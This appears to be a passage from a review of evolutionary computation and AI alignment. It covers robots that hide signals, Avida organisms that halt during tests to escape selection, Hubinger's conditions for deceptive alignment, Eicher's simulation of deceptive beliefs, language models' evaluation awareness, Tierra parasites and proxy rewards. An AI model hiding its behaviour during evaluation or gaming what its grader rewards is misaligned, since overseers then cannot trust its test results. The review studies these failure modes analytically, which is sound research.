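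The information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, about what it would be if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the other three 16% of the time. Robots that lit up at the food then attracted competitors and lost points, and the information fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, the robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

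The light always carried some information, however. As it became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near the food did less harm and selection against it weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250 reduced signalling near the food by a third. The light did not become less informative, because the robots also became better foragers and more of them gathered at the food.

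Lehman and colleagues add that some competing robots still lit up after finding food, but drove behind it, where the others couldn't see the light. They cite a personal communication for this and give no count of how often it happened. The behavior is weak evidence that the robots were trying to hide the light, since a steering habit that happened to put the food between a robot and its rivals would have the same effect.

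The same caution applies to "deceptive". A single negative connection from the food sensor to the light would keep a robot's light off at the food. In the 2007 design, the robot's only memory was a signal from the food or poison sensor that faded by half in about 0.7 seconds after the robot drove away. A network like this can mislead other robots, but it cannot represent what they believe.

### The conditions for deceptive alignment

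Deceptive alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, requires much more than a misleading effect. In their example, an agent's own objective is to reach corner B of a small grid, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. The agent has five attempts, and training can change it only after the first and second. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its objective and can go to B three times. An agent that knows all this and cares about all five attempts does better by pretending at first that its objective is to reach A.

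Deceptive alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, requires a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that searches among possible actions. The robots' networks did no such search; they converted sensor readings directly into movement and light. Neither account of the Avida organisms suggests that they compared possible actions before halting. Hubinger and colleagues also set three further conditions, and the experiments meet none of them.

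*The objective must extend across updates.* An agent that cares only about the present attempt has no reason to give up B now to reach it later. Halting in the test benefited an Avida organism's descendants, which explains why the genome spread, but the organism did not need to value its descendants or anything else for that to happen. The robots likewise had no stored preference about later generations.

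*The system must model the fact that something selects it, and have some idea of the criterion.* Hubinger and colleagues require only a model of the selection pressure, not of the process behind it, and they suggest that training itself could supply this knowledge in small pieces. The Avida organisms still don't meet this condition. Some responded to numbers that happened to accompany the test, and the response became useless once Ofria changed the numbers. Others performed an operation half the time and did not detect the test, since they behaved in the same random way inside and outside it. The robots misled their competitors but not the program that selected them, which correctly scored the time they spent at food and poison.

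*The system must expect the threat of modification to end.* The agent in the grid switches to B because it knows that training is over. An Avida organism resumed copying because the input numbers were different. Halting helped genomes survive only because the danger then passed, at least until the next mutation, but no organism had to expect that. Scoring continued throughout each trial for the robots, so they had no safe period to wait for.

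### Why concealment without a plan still matters

The Avida case is worth taking seriously partly because it required so few conditions. The test eliminated organisms that showed a trait that was useful everywhere else, and genomes could vary in whether they showed the trait during the test. Given enough mutations, selection favored genomes that hid the trait only during the test. This misleads the experimenter as badly as if the organisms had planned it. The problem is not limited to Ofria's set-up, since other self-copying programs have evolved to halt during validation and replicate afterwards.

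An Avida organism that halts on certain numbers can no longer conceal its behavior if the numbers change, whereas an agent with a plan could look for other signs of a test. This is a good reason not to treat these organisms as small examples of deceptive alignment, but the limitation applies to individuals more than to populations. When Ofria removed the cue that organisms had been using, the population evolved a method that needed no cue.

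Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studies a related problem in a simulated population of AI models. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how much it helps the model score on an alignment test and another for how much good it does. Models that score well leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it helps on the test but does harm. When the two numbers were unrelated, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start was about 25%, and selection raised the share to about 35%. When the numbers matched perfectly, the share fell to zero.

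In a more elaborate version of the simulation, deception fell significantly without hurting test performance only when Eicher combined mutation with changing test questions and an evaluator that improved over time. The beliefs here cannot detect a test, so the result concerns selection by an imperfect measure rather than recognizing a test.

Eicher also points to evaluation awareness in language models, their ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and takes its rapid development as a sign that appearing aligned has evolutionary value. The comparison with Avida holds only if training favoured models because they noticed tests, but a model could also recognize a test because it has read about similar ones. The problem is more serious in language models because some can act on a description of what their grader rewards, which Avida's organisms could not do. The late version of o3 that Højmark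 and colleagues tested is one example.

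## Replication where no fitness function was written

Avida's organisms earned extra processor time for performing logical operations that the experimenters had chosen. An older system, Tierra, rewarded no task. Its creator, the biologist Thomas Ray, argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that selection by a written score "can never be as creative as natural selection". He expected programs that simply copied themselves in a crowded memory to evolve ways of exploiting one another that no designer would have thought of.

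### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory, which Ray called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program, originally to debug the simulator, and put one copy in the soup. This "ancestor" does nothing except reproduce. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts the two addresses to get its length, and reserves a block of memory that long. It then copies itself there one instruction at a time and splits off the copy, which starts running on its own. Making the first copy takes 839 steps.

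The programs take turns running, each for a small slice of processor time. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and those that cause errors move up, so old and faulty programs tend to be deleted first. Copying errors and other random faults create variation. A program can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run instructions that belong to others.

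That last rule made parasites possible. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. One flipped bit can turn the first pattern into the second, so that the program stops searching for its end too early. It then calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces an offspring of that length, without the copying routine. This offspring cannot reproduce on its own. But when it calls the missing routine, the simulator searches the surrounding memory for the right pattern. If an ancestor is within range, the offspring uses the ancestor's routine to copy itself.

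Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps of a run. Copying 45 instructions takes less time than copying 80, so the parasites spread until hosts became scarce. Their calls to host code then failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. Other types of program evolved later.

| Length | Type | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Ran its own copying routine |
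| 45 | Parasite | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resistant host | Copied itself, while nearby 45-instruction parasites died out |
| 51 | Evading parasite | Coexisted with a resistant host |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Copied itself, and made parasites copy it too |
| 61 | Social hyper-parasite | Reproduced only beside similar programs, which passed control to one another |
| 27 | Cheater | Sat between social programs and captured control as it passed |

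Ray explains how the hyper-parasite worked, but not how the resistance did. After each reproduction, the hyper-parasite's code measures the hyper-parasite again and stores its address and length in the processor running the code. If that processor belongs to a parasite, these values replace the parasite's own, and the processor copies the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction.

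The programs also became more efficient. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that the shortest self-copying program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced in 146 steps. A longer run produced a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, which reduced the loop's overhead. Human programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling.

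### Replicators from random bytes

Ray wrote the first replicator by hand, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one in *Computational Life*. Most of their experiments used BFF, a variant of a minimal programming language. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and two of those copy a byte from one place to another. The soup started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs end to end in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, then split it and returned both halves to the soup. A running program can change any byte in the pair, so one half may overwrite the other with a copy of itself. The number of programs never changes, so each copy replaces existing code.

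To detect replicators among so many programs, the researchers compared the soup's entropy, which depends only on how often each byte value occurs, with its compressed size in bits per byte, which also falls when sequences repeat. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits per byte and do not compress, so the difference is zero. If copies of one program with 64 different bytes fill the soup, the entropy is 6 bits per byte but the compressed size is close to zero, so the difference is nearly 6. A sudden rise in the difference therefore shows that a replicator has taken over.

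The researchers also labelled every byte with the time and place of its first appearance, and copying a byte copied its label. When a replicator took over, a few labels came to dominate the soup. In one run, the labels led back to a single program around epoch 2,355.

Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. To test whether replicators had been present by chance from the start, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found only three takeovers. When they planted one handwritten replicator at the start, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. They also switched off mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, and replicators still took over in about half of the runs. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

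Two of these researchers and three new colleagues have since revised that conclusion. The 2024 measure detected a replicator only once it had spread, so *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for individual programs. The test pairs a program with random bytes, pairs the resulting copy with new random bytes, and so on for five generations. The program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive reliably.

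In a slightly different version of the language, the soup produced its first replicator after an average of 5 million programs. Drawing programs at random took 29 million, but drawing instructions half the time and other bytes the other half took only 450,000. This last method had a slight advantage, because it used the researchers' knowledge of which bytes were instructions. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, although a replicator cannot spread without it.

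Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found no replicators after billions of executions in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, or in a variant of it. The shortest replicators they could write by hand took 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in the variant, though either could take over once introduced. Long replicators are far less likely than short ones to appear by chance, even though the odds improve because many different sequences can do the same job. A particular sequence of 4 bytes appears at a given place in about one random program in 4 billion, and a particular sequence of 25 bytes in about one in 10⁶⁰.

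### Copying and arithmetic in 32 bytes

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues combined spontaneous replication with a task. Each program was 32 random bytes, which an emulator ran as code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided 524,288 programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a polynomial to calculate, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*.

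In each epoch, the computer first ran a program alone on three inputs. If all three answers were right, the program was almost certain to run jointly with a partner, usually a neighbour. Otherwise, the probability was 0.3. As in the BFF soup, the system never copied programs, so a program that solved its polynomial perfectly but could not copy itself left no descendants.

The first replicators to spread consisted of one pair of instructions repeated 16 times. Each pair copied two bytes, so copying took up the entire program, and the number of solved tasks fell as these replicators spread. Later, replicators based on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, replaced them. These need as few as four bytes for copying, which leaves the rest free for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks rose again. LDIR replicators also took over when there were no tasks, because they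 withstand mutation better, but tasks made the takeover much faster.

Populations also solved the tasks less often when programs had to copy themselves. When the system did the copying, populations solved the quadratic tasks in over 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50–60% when replication had to evolve. For the cubic tasks, the corresponding rates were 21–31% and 4–7%.

The researchers also charged programs for the time they spent on the test. A program that gave correct answers in an average of *k* steps, out of a maximum of 512, had a probability of interacting of

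*p* = 1 − *C* × *k* / 512,

where *C* set the size of the charge, normally 0.3. A program that finished in 26 steps had a probability of 0.985, and one that never stopped had 0.7. The evolved programs consistently included an instruction to halt once they had the answer.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently in the test. The emulator put the input, a number from 0 to 15, in a storage location called register D. When two programs interacted, D always started at zero. Some programs halted if D was not zero. Others skipped their copying code, which saved 32 to 46 steps. Copying achieved nothing in the test because the system discarded the copy. With *C* at 0.3, saving 46 steps raises the chance of interacting by only 2.7 percentage points, but conditional halting became more common as the researchers increased *C*.

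One program that calculates *n*² uses very few bytes to make copying depend on whether D is zero. When D is not zero, the processor reads the two bytes of the LDIR instruction as part of a memory address, so it copies nothing. When D is zero, the program jumps back to a slightly different starting point, and the processor reads the same two bytes as an instruction to copy.

This resembles the way Ofria's organisms halted when they received the test's numbers, but halting let those organisms escape a test that deleted fast replicators. The Z80 test penalized the time copying took rather than copying itself, so hiding replication gave the programs no advantage, and selection only removed wasted steps.

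### Whether replicating is a goal

It is natural to describe such programs as having goals. Ray, for example, told the University of Delaware's Messenger that Tierra's programs "kept coming up with ways to exploit each other".

Replication is the selection criterion almost by definition, since programs that don't leave copies disappear. This reveals little about any particular program. Successful programs in Tierra differed from the rest by being short, causing few errors and resisting the parasites present at the time.

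The case for an apparent goal is stronger. Philosophers often look for two signs of goal-directed behaviour: persistence, or getting back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity, or reaching the same end from different starting points. An LDIR replicator can copy itself whatever its partner contains, and it often still can after several mutations. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and its close relatives, the populations evolved a loop around a simpler instruction that copies one byte at a time. Similarly, one run of Tierra produced programs that had lost the pattern marking their end and found their length by measuring half of themselves and doubling it.

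However, most of this flexibility belongs to populations. If someone disabled LDIR, an individual replicator that relied on it would stop copying itself and would not switch to another method. By Kenton and colleagues' test, that program is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a change in what its actions do. Its behaviour is also easy to describe without a goal, since the four-byte replicator only copies 32 bytes into the adjacent space.

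The programs that use register D come closest to individual flexibility, since they copy themselves only when copying is useful. But if a researcher put the number 5 in D before an interaction, the program that calculates *n*² would skip its copying code even with a partner beside it. The program responds to the number in D, which is linked to the presence of a partner only by the emulator's settings.

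The counter in Tierra's ancestor may be the best candidate for an internal goal. The ancestor stores its length, subtracts one for each instruction it copies, and stops copying when the count reaches zero. This is a little like a thermostat comparing the temperature with its setting, but the ancestor never checks the copy. When a mutant calculated its length as 45, its counter reached zero as usual, even though the offspring lacked the routine it needed to reproduce.

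Parasites also copied whatever program was at the address stored in their processors. Once a parasite's processor held the address and length of a hyper-parasite, the parasite copied the hyper-parasite instead. The address and length determined what the parasite copied, but they were no more its goal than the page on a photocopier is the photocopier's goal. The parasite did not rank outcomes or choose between actions by comparing their results. The same is true of the Z80 programs, whose branches follow a fixed rule. None of these programs is a mesa-optimizer, and there is no good reason to say that they want to replicate.

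Replicators can cause trouble without wanting anything. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly because self-copying code that evolved on a real one might be hard to eradicate.

### What the designer still decides

In Ray's words, Tierra's creatures "invent their own fitness functions". This fairly describes the parasites, since Ray never specified that resisting them would be an advantage. But designers influence selection in other ways, such as by deciding how to share out scarce resources. Ray could make each program's slice of processor time proportional to its length raised to some power. A power below 1 favoured short programs. A power of 1 favoured neither short nor long programs, and they stayed near 80 instructions for a long time before abruptly growing to between 400 and 800. In one run, selection for large size produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

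The instruction set matters too. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the BFF experiments rely on a fixed interpreter, the software that reads and carries out the instructions. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), programs in such systems copy only a description of themselves. The machinery that turns the description into a working organism is part of the simulated world's laws, so it never has to evolve or reproduce, whereas a living cell has to copy its machinery as well as its genes.

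The rules for interaction can supply part of the copying method. The first Z80 replicators copied themselves by pushing bytes onto the stack, an area of memory for temporary storage. As Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain, the emulator starts the stack at the end of the joined memory, so whatever the first program pushes is written into its partner. If the stack started elsewhere, the same instructions would write to a different place.

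Whether programs exploit one another also depends on the rules of their environment. Tierra's parasites could evolve because Ray let programs run one another's code. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-replicating programs in social dilemmas converge on strategies that do not destroy others, even when they must solve tasks together to get energy.

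## Why selection can favour an inner goal other than fitness

Tierra's programs reproduced without judging anything, but a creature that learns during its life needs some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Its own fitness is a poor guide, because its descendants can't all be counted until after its death, when it can no longer use the information. Births happen earlier, but they are rare and depend on luck. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter between humans has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth. Someone who learned only from births would need a great many encounters to find out what made a birth more likely. The economist Arthur Robson had argued that evolution can ease this problem by making intermediate things, such as certain nutrients, rewarding in themselves.

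### A forager with twelve days to live

A hypothetical creature lives for twelve days and spends each day at one of two patches. The rich patch provides a meal every day and the other provides nothing. Each meal gives the creature a 10% chance of producing an offspring. Which patch is rich varies from one lifetime to the next, so the genome cannot store its location. Instead, the creature inherits a learning rule. It tries each patch once, then spends the other ten days wherever the reward was higher, or picks a patch at random if the rewards were equal.

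Suppose it also inherits a reward of one point per meal. After two days it has identified the rich patch, so it eats 1 + 10 = 11 meals and has 1.1 offspring on average.

Now suppose the reward is one point per offspring. The creature's trial day at the rich patch produces an offspring only 10% of the time. Otherwise both patches score zero and it chooses one at random. It therefore settles at the rich patch with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and averages 6.5 meals and 0.65 offspring. Choosing a patch at random every day would give 0.6 offspring. Selection favours the creature whose reward ignores offspring, because that creature leaves more of them on average.

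A creature rewarded for offspring does better if it follows a more patient rule, alternating between patches until its first birth and then staying put. It can then expect about 0.75 offspring. If it lived for 1,000 days, it could expect 99.1, versus 99.9 with the food reward. The food reward has a large advantage only when life is short compared with the wait for a birth.

### The optimal reward framework

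Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put this problem in general terms. They worked in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase its total reward. Their framework treats the reward function as something that selection can choose, and it can be written in two steps:

*W*(*r*, *P*) = 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], where *E* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *E*⟩

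*r*ₒₚₜ = the *r* in *R* that makes *W*(*r*, *P*) largest

Here *A* is the agent, including its senses and its learning rule, and *R* is the set of reward functions it could use. *P* is a probability distribution over environments, and *E* is one environment drawn at random from it (shown by the sign ~). The history *h* is everything the agent observes and does during its life in *E* while learning from the reward function *r*. *F* gives *h* a fitness score, and 𝔼 takes the average over environments and over chance events within a life. *W* is the average fitness of agents that learn from *r*, and *r*ₒₚₜ is the optimal reward function.

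For the forager, *A* is the rule of trying each patch once, *P* gives each patch a 50% chance of being the rich one, and *F* is the number of offspring. If *R* contains only the food reward and the offspring reward, *r*ₒₚₜ is the food reward.

*R* always includes a *fitness-based reward*, which translates fitness into reward as directly as possible, such as one point per birth. By definition, then, the optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based one. Experiments can show how much better the optimal reward does and what it rewards. Engineers use the same formula, for example in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025).

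### Thirst, boxes and hidden worms

The 2009 paper describes two experiments. In the first, a simulated creature lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. These locations varied between lifetimes. The creature's fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again.

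Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions that assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but some penalties were so large that the creature did not eat often enough because it was avoiding thirst.

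In the second experiment, the creature had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food was available for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised opening a box less than other hungry states (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The creature therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes without benefit, and was ready when food appeared. With the best fitness-based reward, it still had to learn at that point that boxes lead to food.

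A longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, adds a third experiment with a different kind of learner. A worm lay at the end of one of three short corridors, and whenever the creature ate it, a new one appeared in one of the other two. The creature could not see the worm until it reached the same square. It built a model of its surroundings from experience and planned with it, but the model could not represent which corridors it had already checked. Its reward for each action was

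*r* = *b*₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b*₂ × (1 − 1/*c*),

where *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards novelty.

| Reward | *b*₁ (eating) | *b*₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the creature moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

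The fitness-based reward did far worse than random movement. The model predicted food wherever the creature had found it before, so the creature got stuck. The best reward weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating.

These experiments show which rewards selection would favour, but not that evolution would find them, because the researchers searched the candidate rewards by computer instead of evolving a population. They also chose the candidates, and included the novelty term because they expected it to help. Some of the gains have little to do with goals. In the first two experiments, rewarding food and giving zero otherwise worked badly, while adding a small penalty for hunger worked much better, even though both rewards favour the same thing. The penalty probably helped because it made untried actions look better than familiar ones, so the creature explored more.

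### Evolving the reward function

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs, to search for rewards in the hunger and thirst world. Each program calculated a reward from the creature's state, and its fitness was how much creatures learning from it ate across a range of environments. With the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward beat the best one from the earlier search, because evolution could use values between those on the researchers' list. Adding the creature's position as an input improved it slightly. Adding two or four inputs of pure noise slowed the search relatively little. These early results came from a deliberately small world, but they show that mutation and selection can find useful rewards without trying every candidate.

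*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), a longer study, identifies three situations in which searching for a reward function is most likely to help: when environments differ between lifetimes, when they change during a lifetime, and when lives are short. According to notes in William Langdon's bibliography of the field, the gain seemed slight when the world stayed the same and larger when it changed or lives were short. The forager's results at 12 and 1,000 days follow the same pattern.

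Random edits to a reward program often produce invalid or incoherent code. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, therefore use one language model to choose what kind of new reward to try and another to write the code. Their system also drops the overall fitness function. A reward survives only if the agent trained on it earns more of it than any other agent in the population, and more than random behaviour would. This selects for goals that an agent can learn to achieve in the available training time, whether or not those goals are useful for anything else.

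The surviving goals also proved somewhat useful for learning set tasks. Bolouri and colleagues took behaviours that had evolved in a card-handling world with no set task, froze them, and trained a new agent to switch among them on ten tasks chosen beforehand. After 10,000 rounds of training, the new agent did better overall than agents trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 rounds. The comparison doesn't count the computation used to evolve the behaviours.

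### Why an unlimited agent would not need a different reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a different reward helps because it makes up for an agent's limitations. To test this, they returned to the three corridors, let the creature see the worm, and varied how many moves ahead it could plan. The creature never had to look more than eight moves ahead to eat the worm.

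A creature that could not plan moved at random, so its reward made no difference. At intermediate planning depths, adding a reward for novelty helped a lot, because a creature too far from food to foresee a meal now searched systematically. In some cases the novelty reward helped at least as much as planning two more moves ahead. When creatures planned eight or more moves ahead, no reward did better than the fitness-based one.

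Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of unlimited agents in general. A reward affects fitness only through the behaviour it produces. If the reward is fitness, an agent that can always find the behaviour with the highest expected reward will find the behaviour with the highest expected fitness, and no other reward can improve on that.

A better reward may only partly compensate for an agent's limitation. When the worm was hidden, an agent with the novelty reward averaged 0.0745 worms per step, while an agent that could remember which corridors it had checked, and plan accordingly, averaged 0.1153.

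Another of their experiments put a dark room in the middle of the grid, where the creature could not tell one square from another. With the fitness-based reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward heavily penalized situations in which the model's predictions were wrong. With that reward, the creature took the longer route around the room, and its intake rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room. The room was harmless, and avoiding it helped only because the creature's model of it was bad, but an observer might conclude that the creature was afraid of the dark.

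Samuelson and Swinkels prove a similar result for a single decision. A creature has to decide whether to eat, with a probability *p* of surviving to reproduce if it does and *q* if it does not. It estimates both from noisy clues, and it eats if

*y* + (estimate of *p* − estimate of *q*) > 0,

where *y* is the pleasure of eating itself. If the creature draws the right conclusions from its clues, the best value of *y* is zero. If it makes mistakes, the best value is almost always something else, because pleasure in the act can offset errors of judgement.

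Better beliefs would also solve the problem, but they are much harder to evolve. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a far larger search. This also means that pleasure is only needed for benefits the animal doesn't understand. In their example, an animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship. Similarly, a forager rewarded only for offspring would recognize the rich patch from its first meal if it knew that meals lead to offspring.

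### When the same reward does harm

The food reward is useful only in certain environments. Suppose each meal gives a 5% chance of an offspring instead of 10%. Or suppose one patch offers two meals a day of a new food that prevents reproduction, while the other offers one ordinary meal. The forager's rule then sends it to the first patch, and it spends only one day of its life where it can reproduce. The table shows expected offspring with the original learning rule.

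| Environment | Food reward | Offspring reward | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Less nourishing meals | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Plentiful food that prevents reproduction | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A reward function *r* is a *proxy drive* if it meets three conditions. First, the agent uses *r* to learn or to choose its actions. Second, a possible life with more reward can have lower fitness than one with less reward. Third, *r* spread because *W*(*r*, *P*) was higher than for rival reward functions in the environments *P* where selection took place.

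The food reward meets the second condition even in the original environment, where a life with eleven meals and no offspring earns more reward than one with six meals and one offspring. It is therefore *different from fitness* in every row of the table. Whether it is also *harmful to fitness* depends on the environment and on the alternative it is compared with. In a new environment *Q*, *r* is harmful compared with another reward *s* if *W*(*r*, *Q*) < *W*(*s*, *Q*). When meals are less nourishing, the forager's fitness halves, but the food reward is still the best of the three options, so it is not harmful there. It is harmful only in the last row, where it leads to lower fitness than not learning at all.

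A reward that looks wrong may thus still improve fitness, which matters when judging the distorted motivation systems that Batali and Grundy found in evolved learners. The worm-hunting creature is an especially clear case. It searched possible actions for those with the highest reward, so it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, except that the researchers built its planner. The base objective was to eat worms, and the mesa-objective was mostly novelty. Even a perfect search over objectives would have chosen a mismatched one, because that was the best objective for a creature with such a poor model.

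### When the other creatures are evolving too

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward *aligned with evolution* when maximizing it also maximizes the agent's fitness. The food reward is aligned in the forager's original environment, because the behaviour that yields the most meals also yields the most offspring on average. It is no longer aligned once some food prevents reproduction. A reward can also be optimal for a limited agent without being aligned. For example, a creature that could maximize the worm hunter's reward perfectly would probably give up some worms for variety.

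The framework assumes a fixed distribution of environments. But when creatures evolve together, each one's environment includes the behaviour of the others. As that behaviour changes, the fitness of any given behaviour changes too, and so does the optimal reward. Abrantes and colleagues conclude that the evolution of rewards has no clear fixed point to converge on. For example, if every forager learned to crowd into the rich patch and food ran short, a reward for avoiding crowds might do better until enough creatures had it for the crowds to disappear.

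Their own solution is a reward, supplied by the simulation, that is always aligned with fitness. At every step, an agent receives a reward for each living agent, itself included, equal to the share of genes the two have in common. An agent with one identical twin and one relative that shares half its genes receives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. At death it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist in future, with later copies counting for less. That number isn't known yet, so the program estimates it from the future rewards that the surviving relatives have learned to predict for themselves.

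They tried this in a world where agents gathered food and could kill one another for it. Agents first learned to attack everyone, then to spare relatives. Eventually the old, infertile ones let younger relatives kill and eat them, which shortened the average life but increased the population. A reward for personal survival would not have produced this. But the method needs a simulator that can count genes across the whole population. The reward is also not guaranteed to be the best one to learn from, even though it is aligned with fitness.

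Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, doubt that those results clearly demonstrate new kinds of social behaviour beyond competition between teams. They tested a similar reward in a simpler setting, in which 64 agents with different six-gene genomes repeatedly chose whether to help one another. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by *c* and raised the other agent's by *b*. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus *h* times the other's payoff, where *h* was the share of genes they had in common, so helping increased the helper's reward when *hb* > *c*. If *b* was twice *c*, an agent gained by helping those that shared more than half its genes. The agents learned to cooperate in line with this condition, known in biology as Hamilton's rule, although none could see another's genes. When each agent's reward was only its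 own payoff, they all stopped helping.

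## The first experiments with inherited motivations

Singh and colleagues searched for good reward functions by testing thousands of candidates on creatures that never reproduced. Almost two decades earlier, the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman had let a population evolve its own reward functions. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), they gave each simulated animal an inherited network that rated how good its situation was. The animals learned from these ratings during their lives, and births and deaths determined which networks later generations inherited. *Learning and evolution* suggests that, in this way, evolution may be able to turn what an animal senses into reinforcement signals that the animal generates for itself.

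### Two inherited networks

*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes how the animals, or agents, lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. At each step an agent moved to one of the four neighbouring squares, and its move determined whether it ate or was eaten. It died if its energy ran out or a predator killed it. Agents could reproduce if they had enough energy, without a fitness function written to select them. An agent could reproduce alone, by copying its genome with mutations, or mix its genome with that of a nearby agent.

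Each agent had two small neural networks. The *action network* turned what the agent sensed, including its own energy level, into a move. The *evaluation network* produced a single number for how good the agent's situation was. The genome set the starting weights, or connection strengths, of both networks. The evaluation network's weights stayed fixed for life, while learning changed the action network's weights. Offspring inherited the starting weights in the genome, with any mutations, but none of what their parents had learned.

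At each step, the agent compared its present evaluation with the previous one. Learning made the agent more likely to repeat its last move in similar situations if the evaluation had risen, and less likely if it had fallen. Ackley and Littman had devised the learning rule in earlier work. *CRBP*, a short explanation of the rule, describes the network's outputs as probabilities, from which the agent draws its move at random. After a success, the rule trains the network towards the outputs it has just produced, and after a failure, towards the opposite outputs.

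The evaluation network therefore determines what the agent learns. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the experiment with public code, because the original paper gave few of its settings. In this version, an agent can see four squares in each direction. The signal from a plant or carnivore is 1 on the next square, falls evenly to 0.5 at four squares, and is zero beyond that. The table uses invented weights to show what an agent would learn if its evaluation were this signal multiplied by an inherited weight.

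| Event | Inherited weight | Change in evaluation | Effect of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves from three squares away from a plant to two | Plants, +1 | +0.17 | Move becomes more likely |
| The agent moves from two squares away from a carnivore to three | Carnivores, −1 | +0.17 | Move becomes more likely |
| The agent moves from two squares away from a carnivore to three | Carnivores, +1 | −0.17 | Move becomes less likely |
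| The agent eats the only plant in view | Plants, +1 | −1 | Move becomes less likely |

Agents using the same learning rule learn to stay near carnivores if one weight is reversed. Even a sensible-looking weight can cause trouble. An agent rewarded only for being near plants would learn to stand beside its food without eating it, because eating a plant removes it from view. A useful evaluator must also reward having energy, by enough to make up for the lost plant. Ackley and Littman relied on evolution to find weights that worked together.

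### How long the populations lasted

Ackley and Littman measured how long each population took to die out. They compared agents that both evolved and learned with agents that only evolved, agents that only learned, agents with fixed random weights and agents that moved at random. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest on average. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

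The original paper included no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each kind of population 4,000 times. Their world was 100 by 100 squares. A plant restored all of an agent's energy, and carnivores could not see an agent in a tree. If any agents were still alive after 2,000 steps, the researchers stopped the run and recorded its length as 2,000 steps.

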